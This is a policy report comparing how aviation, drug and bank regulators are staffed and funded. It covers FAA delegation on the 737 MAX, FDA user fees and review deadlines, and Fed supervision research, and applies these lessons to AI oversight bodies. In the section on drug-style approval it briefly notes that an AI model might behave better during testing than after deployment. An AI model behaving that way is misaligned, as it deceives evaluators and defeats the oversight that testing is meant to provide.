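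The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 87 certification plans. Delegating the MCAS approval was defensible given what the FAA's engineers knew at the time. The version they had seen worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees.

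During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA didn't analyse the software in detail until after the Lion Air crash.

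Some of the employees acting for the FAA also failed to tell it about a safety problem. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four unit members knew about the simulator result, and none told the FAA. Pressure from managers may help explain why. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

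The House committee blamed both Boeing and what it called "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But both the committee and the inspector general found that the certification engineers didn't know about the stronger MCAS, which is the finding that matters most for staffing.

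More overseers might not have helped much. With 80 people instead of 40, the FAA's Boeing office would have had one for every 19 unit members, but Boeing could still have left the change out of its documents. Some FAA staff also knew about the change but didn't tell the right colleagues, much as the NRC didn't warn Three Mile Island's operators after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse. A bigger office would, however, give each engineer fewer projects and more time to ask what has changed since the last review.

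The FAA also had analysts who could estimate the danger. After the Lion Air crash, they calculated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed about three months after that analysis.

### The reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. The FAA must review the assumptions behind a critical or novel design feature before delegating any findings about that feature. It must also approve each new unit member. Managers who interfere with unit members' delegated work face penalties.

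These provisions closely match the failures on the MAX, but the FAA took a long time to put them into practice. It published the revised ODA procedures only in fiscal year 2025, around four years after the law passed. The procedures strengthen its oversight of unit members and explain how to deal with interference. In the meantime, the FAA had set up a team to review allegations of interference, according to its *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* for fiscal year 2025. It has also recruited more certification engineers and systems engineering experts to oversee delegated work, although it lost more engineers overall than it hired.

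### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after the Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work.

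The failure on the Alaska Airlines jet happened in production, so better design checks wouldn't have prevented it. Delegation wasn't an obvious cause either. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, so it issued this jet's certificate itself. But by the time an aircraft is ready for its certificate, an interior panel hides the bolts. To catch the problem, an inspector would have had to be on the factory floor at the right moment or notice that the repair paperwork was incomplete.

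The FAA responded by sending more inspectors to factories, auditing products more often and embedding inspectors in some production work. In a six-week audit after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork.

The FAA also capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the quality of the work. A cap like this takes very few staff to enforce, because finished aircraft are easy to count. It also removes the reward for rushing, which extra inspectors could not do. The FAA still needed people in the factory to find defects such as missing bolts.

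The FAA loosened both restrictions in 2025. At the end of September it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch aircraft being built. The door plug accident supports that argument, since a final inspection had missed the fault. In October the FAA raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month.

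Planned staffing for 2026 and 2027 may not keep up with the faster production. The FAA's workforce model has 53 non-supervisory inspectors for large transport manufacturing in both years, down from 57. The table assumes that all of them work only on the 737 MAX, which overstates the attention each aircraft gets because they also cover other aircraft. It also assumes that each inspector has about 1,500 hours a year for direct work, close to the NRC's figure for its own staff.

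| | 57 inspectors, 38 aircraft a month | 53 inspectors, 42 aircraft a month |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per year | 456 | 504 |
| Aircraft per inspector | 8 | 9.5 |
| Inspector hours per aircraft | About 190 | About 160 |

The FAA has asked Congress to fund 24 new posts in Aircraft Certification and 21 in Flight Standards in fiscal year 2027, at a total cost of $5.3 million. It says it wants more inspectors on factory floors at Boeing, at Spirit AeroSystems, which makes 737 fuselages, and at other manufacturers. The FAA also drafted new instructions for overseeing factories after the inspector general criticised its handling of Boeing, but it was still testing them when it published its 2026 workforce plan, two years after the accident.

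### Whether the FAA could do without delegation

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. The new employees would more than double the safety organisation's present staff. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to hire them, because it already fails to replace the engineers who leave, and most engineers with the right experience work for the manufacturers.

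Company engineers also know their own designs better than a visiting official can. A specialist with ten years' experience of one kind of landing gear will notice things that a government engineer who covers several manufacturers may miss. Supporters can also point out that US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while company employees did much of the certification work. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft the FAA had certified.

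Critics answer that an agency which delegates most of the work gradually loses the ability to judge it. Engineers keep their skills by reviewing designs, and an FAA engineer who mainly audits Boeing's procedures gets less practice. The agency also needs technical knowledge to decide what to delegate. On the 737 MAX, it made that decision using an out-of-date description from Boeing.

The critics are right about the danger, but Elwell's figures make full independence unrealistic. Delegation seems reasonable for routine findings, such as whether a seat meets a strength rule that hundreds of earlier seats have met. It is much riskier for a new system that can override the pilots. The FAA therefore needs enough good engineers of its own to examine the new and dangerous parts of each design, and to take back delegated findings when a design changes. It needs far fewer than 10,000 engineers for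 this, though the MAX case does little to show how many.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI companies do most of the safety testing of their own models, but without the public oversight that comes with delegation in aviation. Boeing's unit members make findings under federal rules for the Federal Aviation Administration, which can reject the findings or take the work back. In the United States and Britain, no agency has to approve a frontier model, so a developer's safety team answers only to the developer.

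AI regulators would need rules to check models against before they could copy the ODA system. An ODA unit member can check a wing against a published strength requirement, but there is no agreed limit on, for example, how much help a model may give someone attacking a power grid. The slow progress with electric aircraft suggests that even an agency with hundreds of engineers can take years to write such rules for a new technology.

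The MCAS change is probably the most useful warning for AI. Developers often keep training a model, or give it new tools, after outside testers have seen an early version. A tester who approved that version could be in the same position as the FAA's engineers, whose assessment was accurate only for an earlier design. An oversight body would need few extra staff to require developers to report significant changes and to allow a new test when a change makes the model more capable.

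Employees who test models would also need protection from their managers and a direct way to reach the government, since Boeing's unit members kept quiet despite their formal duty to the FAA. Outside evaluators could check some of the developers' work, but they too depend on developers to tell them what has changed.

The EU AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, about as many as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. But the FAA office had only one manufacturer to oversee, detailed rules to apply and hundreds of engineers elsewhere in the agency to call on. The EU unit has to cover every company that offers a frontier model in Europe.

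## Medicines: reviewers, fees and deadlines

Drug companies test their own products, as aircraft makers do, but drug company employees can't approve the results on the regulator's behalf. In the United States, FDA staff decide whether a company may sell a new medicine, and fees from the companies they judge pay for most of their work.

### Staff, budget and fees

The FDA's drug centre has 5,813 full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of $2.23 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026*. This budget is about 223 times CAISSI's. Company fees cover $1.74 billion, or 78%, of the drug centre's budget, and taxpayers cover the rest. Another 1,116 staff work on medicines in the FDA's field offices and laboratories.

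Prescription drug fees pay for 2,820 posts at the centre, and these staff are the closest match to people who would examine a new AI model. Many others at the centre don't review new drugs. Fees from makers of generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, pay for 1,728 posts.

In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, a company pays the FDA $4.6 million to submit a drug application with clinical trial data and half as much for one without, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fees from two full-price applications would nearly fund CAISI for a year. The FDA charges the same fee however long the review takes, whereas the NRC bills nuclear companies by the hour.

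The fees also allow a rough estimate of how many applications the FDA gets. The FDA sets its charges so that application fees bring in 20% of the prescription drug programme's revenue and annual company fees bring in the rest. Base revenue for 2026 was about $1.43 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. A fifth of that is $287 million, equal to the fees for 61 full-price applications. The real number of applications is higher, because the FDA charges half the fee for some and exempts others, including many for rare diseases. The centre approved 50 drugs with new active ingredients in 2024.

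The table divides three staff counts by 61. The middle row includes people outside the drug centre because the FDA lists five parts of the agency that support the prescription drug programme, including one that reviews vaccines and gene therapies.

| Staff counted, fiscal year 2026 | FTE | Per full-price application |
|---|---|---|
| Drug centre posts paid for by prescription drug fees | 2,820 | 46 |
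| All FDA posts paid for by those fees | 3,794 | 62 |
| Whole drug centre | 5,813 | 95 |

At 46 staff per application, UK AISI's technical staff could handle about two applications a year. That ratio overstates the staff time spent on each application, because the same staff also advise companies on trials of drugs that may never reach an application, review changes to medicines already on sale and watch for side effects. It leaves out everyone who works on the trials, because companies employ or pay them.

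### How a review works

A company tests a new molecule on animals and then, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company, so it can object to a poor trial before the company has wasted years on it.

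The company then submits its application, a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data. A team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists reviews it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explains that the FDA has the legal power to see patient data as well as the company's summary. Its statisticians can therefore redo the calculations.

For drugs with new active ingredients, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. Both periods start 60 days after the company applies. The FDA's action can be a refusal, after which the company may fix the problems and try again. The FDA met the deadline for 96% of standard applications in fiscal year 2024 and 93% of priority ones in 2023.

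Under a pilot voucher programme, the FDA now promises some companies a much quicker decision if they agree to make a medicine more affordable, manufacture it in the United States or meet an unmet health need. Eighteen products received vouchers in 2025. Unless the FDA hires more people for the pilot, these faster reviews may leave fewer reviewers for other companies' products.

After approving a drug, the FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and can change the drug's label or take the drug off the market. It also asks for further trials, but companies have less reason to finish them once they can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

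Companies pay for trials, which are the main cost of this system. FDA reviewers mostly judge evidence produced by others, whereas UK AISI's staff must design and run many of their own tests. An AI testing body would therefore assess fewer products than a drug regulator with the same number of staff.

### What the 1992 fee law did

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 offers a rare chance to see what happens when a regulator gets a lot more money. Drug companies, which had complained about slow reviews, agreed to pay fees, and in return the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The agency used the fees to hire reviewers, and its drug review staff grew by well over half in the first decade.

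Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that fall, nearly seven months, to the user-fee law. The rest would probably have happened without it. Much of the law's effect came in its first five years, which suggests the first new reviewers made more difference than later ones.

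An overlapping group of economists, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), then estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. They estimated that the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

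The economists deliberately made a high estimate of the harm by attributing every withdrawal after 1992 to the law and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But they counted only withdrawals, so the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The benefits are also uncertain, because the economists calculated them from drug sales and didn't observe patients living longer. The law probably did more good than harm, but the exact ratio is doubtful.

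Carpenter, a Harvard professor who has long studied the FDA, was more worried about the deadlines. In 2008 he, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, meaning that the FDA withdrew them or gave them a "black box" warning, its most serious kind. Their corrected figures show such problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. They had first published 14% and 3%.

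The FDA rejected the finding, saying it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, described the deadlines as guidelines and said "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had also left out many.

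The percentages represent about 13 problem drugs near the deadlines and 11 among the others, so a few mistakes could change the result a lot. Drugs approved at the last moment may also have been harder cases from the start, in which case the deadline didn't cause the problems. Still, the pattern remained after the corrections, and a tired team with a week left might plausibly settle a doubt in the company's favour.

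Carpenter and his co-authors, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argued that the FDA could get the same speed with less risk by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". The 1992 law showed that new staff and deadlines together can make reviews much faster, but because it introduced both at once, its results can't show whether they were right.

### The 2025 cuts and the next fee agreement

In March 2025 the US health department said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare reviewers and inspectors. The FDA's human drugs programme, which covers the drug centre and field staff, fell 14%, from 8,057 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2025 to 6,929 in 2026. Posts paid for by prescription drug fees fell 17%, from 3,418 to 2,854. Some of those posts belonged to support staff, but reviewers also lose time when there is no one to schedule meetings or maintain databases.

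The fall may have been smaller than it looks. The 2025 figure may be a plan rather than a count, because it is higher than the 7,542 for 2024 even though the cuts began halfway through the fiscal year. The 2026 figure is almost the same as that for 2023. The programme's budget rose by 3% in 2026, so comparing budgets alone would make it seem that the FDA had gained capacity.

It is too early to tell whether the cuts have slowed reviews, because the FDA's latest published results on its deadlines for new drugs are for 2023 and 2024, before the cuts. Managers can also protect those deadlines by moving staff away from work without deadlines, such as monitoring drugs already on sale. The FDA planned 65 analyses in 2025 with Sentinel, a system that searches health records and insurance claims for safety problems. It completed 55, then lowered its target to 50 for 2026 and 2027. The cuts may not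 be the reason, but a regulator under pressure could easily scale back this kind of work without delaying approvals.

The law authorising the fees expires at the end of September 2027. Congress renews it every five years, after the FDA negotiates new fees and targets with the industry. The generic drug and biosimilar fees are due for renewal at the same time, and together the three programmes pay for about 80% of the drug centre's posts. This arrangement gives companies some influence over how their regulator works, though they also want it to have enough reviewers.

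The administration has ideas for changing the fee system from 2028. Marty Makary, who led the FDA when it prepared its 2027 budget request, considered lower fees for companies that run their first human trials in the United States and higher fees for those that run them abroad, according to BioSpace's *FDA's 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic*. The change might attract research to the United States, but it would tie the FDA's income to something other than the cost of reviewing drugs.

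The FDA loses the right to collect and spend fees if Congress's own funding for the agency falls below a set minimum, so Congress can't simply let fees replace public money. The 2027 budget request includes $41.6 million to stay above that minimum. An AI regulator that relied on fees would need a similar rule, or its taxpayer funding could shrink whenever developers paid more.

### Europe's shared reviewers

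The European Medicines Agency (EMA) needs only about 900 staff because national agencies do most of the scientific work. For each application, the EMA's medicines committee chooses two of its members, usually from different countries, to lead the assessment, and they assemble teams of experts, mostly from national agencies. The committee then recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. Counting only the EMA's own staff would therefore leave out the national experts who assess medicines, just as counting only France's nuclear inspectors would leave out their technical institute.

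With this system, a specialist in Portugal or Denmark can review a medicine for the whole EU. But the EMA depends on national agencies it doesn't control, which have their own work and can lose staff to budget cuts. Its small central staff hasn't led to weak standards, though. Carpenter and Ezell write that Europe was once more lenient than the United States but gradually moved towards the American approach, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter.

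The EU AI Office can't borrow experts on anything like this scale. Its scientific panel only gives advice, while the EMA's national teams carry out whole reviews.

### The case for approving AI models like medicines

Supporters of drug-style approval want governments to require developers to show that the most capable models are safe before releasing them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that this would make companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect. Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Fines are a weaker incentive because a rich technology company can treat them as another annual expense.

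The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies AI and data, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It concluded that the models were at least as complex and could be just as dangerous. It recommended independent audits and approval before release. Regulators in fields such as health could then decide which uses to approve, so a hospital might not be allowed to diagnose patients with a model that was legal to sell for other purposes.

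The institute wants such a regulator to have at least as much funding as regulators of nuclear power, aviation or medicines, partly from developers' fees. It cites Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has £140 million a year and over 1,000 staff, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, which has about £90 million. UK AISI's £60 million is already two-thirds of ONR's funding, but UK AISI doesn't have to approve anything. Funding in proportion to size would mean at least £540 million to £840 million a year for the EU, which the institute describes as more than six times the size of Britain.

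At the FDA's ratio of 46 staff per submission, a regulator reviewing 20 models a year would employ roughly 920 people. That is almost four times as many as UK AISI but only about a sixth as many as the FDA's drug centre. This fits with *Certified Safe*, which expects an AI regulator to need less money than the FDA.

### Why approval may not work as well for AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators know enough to run this system yet. Drug trials measure a chosen outcome, called an endpoint, such as survival. Reviewers often accept a substitute that appears sooner, such as a shrinking tumour, although experts still argue about how reliable such substitutes are. AI testers have no well-established measure of catastrophic risk. A biology exam score, for example, doesn't prove whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

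A large drug trial lets statisticians estimate how often a medicine damages the liver, because doctors know what liver damage looks like and the patients are similar enough to compare. Testers can also run an AI model thousands of times, but they mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

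An AI model is also harder to define than a drug. A pill on sale should be the same as the pill in the trial, but an AI model can change after testing, as MCAS did, and customers can sometimes modify it. Reviewers could never keep up if every change needed a new approval, but if very few did, the approval might soon apply to a model that nobody used any more. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that developers declare planned and foreseeable changes in their first risk assessment. This would help with routine updates but not with unexpected changes.

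An approval decision before release may also come too late, because thieves could steal a model that the regulator had refused, whereas a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf. Partly for this reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should also need government approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a weaker requirement, that developers notify the regulator before starting one.

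Approval is still possible. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and since 1962 companies have also had to prove that their drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules, such as requiring developers to report incidents, could help AI regulators learn what to measure. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw, because the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

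Other critics worry more about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can survive long waits that start-ups can't. Experience under the 1992 fee law supports part of this argument, because faster drug reviews seem to have brought large benefits. It also suggests that more reviewers can shorten the wait. But even the FDA's ten-month standard would be too slow if developers replaced their models every few months.

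The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that a White House order on frontier AI had in practice created something like an "FDA for AI" in the United States. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks because of safety concerns, and OpenAI delayed a new ChatGPT model after a reported request from the White House. Cato complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. A drug company can discuss its trial design with the FDA in advance and knows roughly when to expect an answer. Hiring more testers wouldn't give AI developers the same certainty unless the government also decided what a model has to do to pass.

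## Banking: supervision in proportion to the size of firms

Unlike a drug regulator, a bank supervisor watches the same firm for as long as it stays open. Supervisors judge whether a bank is sound and tell it what to fix, sometimes before it has broken any rule. This differs from regulation, which means writing rules and enforcing them in court. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) explains that a rule can respond only to facts a court could verify, such as a shortage of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). A supervisor can also act on a judgment that a bank's managers don't understand its risks.

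### How supervisors watch a large bank

Each of the largest banks has its own team of supervisors, who follow the bank's figures, meet its managers throughout the year and examine particular subjects in depth, such as property lending or computer security. Small banks see their supervisors mostly at examination time. Records from the Federal Reserve, one of several agencies that supervise US banks, show that supervisors' hours at the smallest banks peak around the annual examination, while hours at the largest stay steady all year.

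The team then rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5. American supervisors rate individual banks under a system called CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market changes. In September 2025, 93% of the banks under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were rated 1 or 2, down from 96% four years earlier.

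When supervisors find a problem, they usually write to the bank privately and demand a fix. American supervisors call these demands "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't respond, supervisors can restrict its growth, stop some of its activities or make it sell assets. Ratings and most demands stay confidential, partly because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether supervision works, and much of the best research comes from Fed economists who can see its records.

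### Staff and budgets

The OCC expected to have 2,767 full-time-equivalent staff and spend $1.20 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. That spending is about 120 times CAISI's budget.

| OCC | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff (FTE) | 3,482 | 2,767 | 2,754 |
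| Staff in supervision (FTE) | 3,090 | 2,455 | 2,443 |
| Spending | $1.30 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.15 billion |

Staff numbers would fall by 21% in 2026 and spending by 8%, so the change in budget understates the staff cut. Much of the staff cut had already happened by the end of fiscal year 2025, when the agency had 3,138 employees. The OCC (2026) counts 66% of them, or about 2,070 people, as examiners.

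The OCC gets no money from Congress. Charges on banks provide about 94% of its income, and the agency's head alone decides how to spend it. This arrangement may help the OCC pay well. Its average salary in 2025 works out at about $182,000 before benefits, more than NIST budgeted for the scientists it wanted to test AI models.

The agency supervises 961 banks and savings associations and 49 offices of foreign banks, so it has fewer than three staff per institution, compared with almost 30 per reactor at the NRC. But the OCC's average describes neither small-town lenders nor some of the largest banks in the world well, so staff relative to assets is a more useful measure. The budget document gives total assets of $16.7 trillion, or about 166 staff per $1 trillion. The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* gives $15.2 trillion for the same date, which raises the ratio to 182.

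The OCC also employs only some of America's bank supervisors. The Fed supervises the holding companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises many smaller banks. In 2017 the Fed spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation, more than the OCC's total of $1.2 billion.

The European Central Bank directly supervised 113 banking groups in January 2025, according to its report on that year. Banks' fees fund its supervision, as they do the OCC's. Each group has a joint team of ECB employees and national supervisors, so the ECB's own headcount would understate the staff involved, as the EMA's does for medicines. The ECB took 2,549 decisions about individual institutions in 2025, but almost half were about whether people were fit to hold senior posts. Only about 4% came from its regular reviews of banks' risks, so the number of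 decisions is a poor guide to how closely it watches a bank.

### How supervision grows with bank size

A bank with ten times the assets needs less than ten times the supervision, according to Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*. They studied the hours Fed staff spent supervising about 770 bank holding companies, each with at least $1 billion in assets, between 1998 and 2014. The average company got about 1,500 hours a year, or three full-time supervisors for every four companies. Those with more than $10 billion in assets got about three times the average.

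Their formula for the hours a bank needs is:

H = e^s × A^α

H is the number of hours, A is the bank's assets and s is the intensity of supervision. Two equally risky banks with the same s have the same chance of getting into trouble. The exponent α determines how fast the hours must grow as the bank's assets grow. If α is 1, hours rise in proportion to assets. If it is below 1, each extra dollar of assets needs fewer hours than the last.

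The researchers estimated α as 0.60 when they measured trouble by failure, 0.52 when they also counted banks rated 4 or 5, and 0.76 when they used very low returns. The table shows how many hours of supervision a bank with $500 billion in assets would need each year if an equally risky bank with $50 billion got 3,000.

| Value of α | Hours for the $500 billion bank | Hours per $1 billion of assets |
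|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 9,900 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 11,900 | 24 |
| 0.76 | 17,300 | 35 |
| 1 (strict proportion) | 30,000 | 60 |

With α at 0.60, splitting a bank into two equal halves would raise the supervisory hours needed by 32%, because supervisors would have to learn about two sets of managers and systems. The estimate based on low returns is weaker evidence than the other two because it isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

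The researchers reported in the 2016 version of their work that the hours supervisors actually spend rise less than in proportion to bank size, but in the 2021 version they find that the hours rise almost in proportion. In the example, the $500 billion bank would get close to 30,000 hours, about two and a half times what it needs to be as safe as the smaller one. The researchers attribute this to supervisors' greater concern about large banks, whose failure would hurt many other firms. A regulator that wants its biggest firms to be safer than the rest therefore saves much less supervisory time from their size than the formula suggests.

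The savings may also be smaller than they appear. The data exclude the hours of OCC and FDIC examiners, who supervise many of the banks inside these companies. Large banks might also fail less often because they lend to many industries and regions, which would partly explain why they need fewer supervisory hours per dollar. Applying the formula to AI developers would mean assuming that large developers are similarly safer or easier to check.

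### Whether more supervision makes banks safer

Supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a simple comparison of banks can make supervision look useless or even harmful. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in supervisory hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, or when it had its two-yearly examination the year before.

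They estimate that doubling the hours cuts the chance of severe trouble, meaning failure or a rating of 4 or 5, by 2.3 percentage points from an average of 5.3%. For failure alone, the estimated cut is about one percentage point, which can't be literally true of an average bank because the average chance of failure is only 0.5%. The estimates are more believable for small changes in hours than for a doubling.

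The same model suggests that the Fed had too few supervisors during the 2007–09 financial crisis. Its supervisory staff later grew by about half. The researchers estimate that if the Fed had started 2007 with its 2014 resources, the risk of trouble would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its aftermath. The Fed also moved staff to the largest banks. Supervisory hours at banks above $10 billion rose by about 90%, after allowing for size and risk, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20%. The shift made large banks safer but raised the average risk across all banks.

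In a rough calculation for 2017, 1% more supervision would have cost the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC $47 million and prevented about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The estimated benefit may be too high, because the calculation applies an average reduction in failures to all $19 trillion of assets, and the giant banks that hold most of those assets rarely fail. But the estimate leaves out the damage that a failure does to the rest of the economy. Two of the three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks, so an independent check would be valuable.

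*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that receive different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. Supervisors in each of the Fed's 12 districts pay extra attention to the largest banks there, so a bank near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks much lower in another. The researchers matched such banks by size, complexity and types of business. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans and steadier earnings, and the difference was greater in downturns. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

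Matching can't rule out every other explanation. For instance, the biggest bank in a region might be more cautious because local customers and politicians watch it closely. If the district has a fixed number of supervisors, extra attention for one bank also leaves less for the others. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that sharing the hours more evenly would make small and risky banks safer while barely changing average risk weighted by bank size.

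The clearest test of what happens when a regulator loses supervisors comes from the 1980s, when the government moved the regional office that supervised savings institutions from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Of the 48 people in the supervision department, 37 left rather than move, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Only two field agents remained for almost 500 savings institutions. In 1986 the national authority sent in 250 staff from elsewhere for six weeks of intensive examinations.

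*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that after the move, institutions in the region made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more because the authorities took longer to close insolvent institutions while their losses grew.

A weak local economy could produce a similar pattern. Asaf Manela (2018), a finance researcher who commented on the study, listed this among the problems such research has to overcome, since hard times can increase risk and reduce supervision at once. The best answer comes from an earlier draft, where Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report no such pattern at similar institutions with a different supervisor. The study is strong evidence that supervision matters. But the region lost almost its entire supervision department,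 including its chief, so the study can't show how much harm a cut of 10% or 20% would do.

### Comparing regulators across countries

The closest academic precedent for comparing oversight bodies by their resources is research on securities regulators, which police share markets. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), a 2006 cross-country study by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer concluded that letting investors sue helped share markets develop, while enforcement by public authorities made almost no difference.

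Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, reached a different answer by measuring regulators' resources. They measured each regulator's staff relative to the country's population and its budget relative to GDP. The two measures can give different results because a regulator in a poor country may have many staff on low pay, while one in a rich country may spend a lot on very few people. A 2008 draft by Jackson and Roe compared these figures with four measures of stock market development, including the total value of shares and the volume of trading, and found that countries with better-resourced regulators tended to have more developed markets. Later studies have also contradicted the 2006 finding on public enforcement.

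One weakness of the comparison is that a large share market may be the reason a country has a large regulator, since it gives the regulator more firms to watch and more fees to collect. Staff totals also don't show how many people work on enforcement, and some regulators oversee insurance or banking as well as shares. A large market isn't necessarily safe, since share prices can rise for years before a crash. The study supports using staff and budgets as measures of public enforcement, but it doesn't show how many staff would keep an industry safe.

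### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. With α at 0.60, supervisors would have needed almost twice as many hours to keep its risk from rising, assuming its business became no riskier as it grew. In fact, its business did become riskier, because it put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

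The Fed's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that supervision hadn't kept up with the bank. A team for regional banks supervised it until 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion and it moved to the large-bank programme. The new team needed time to get to know the bank. Across the system, banking assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, partly because of inflation, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

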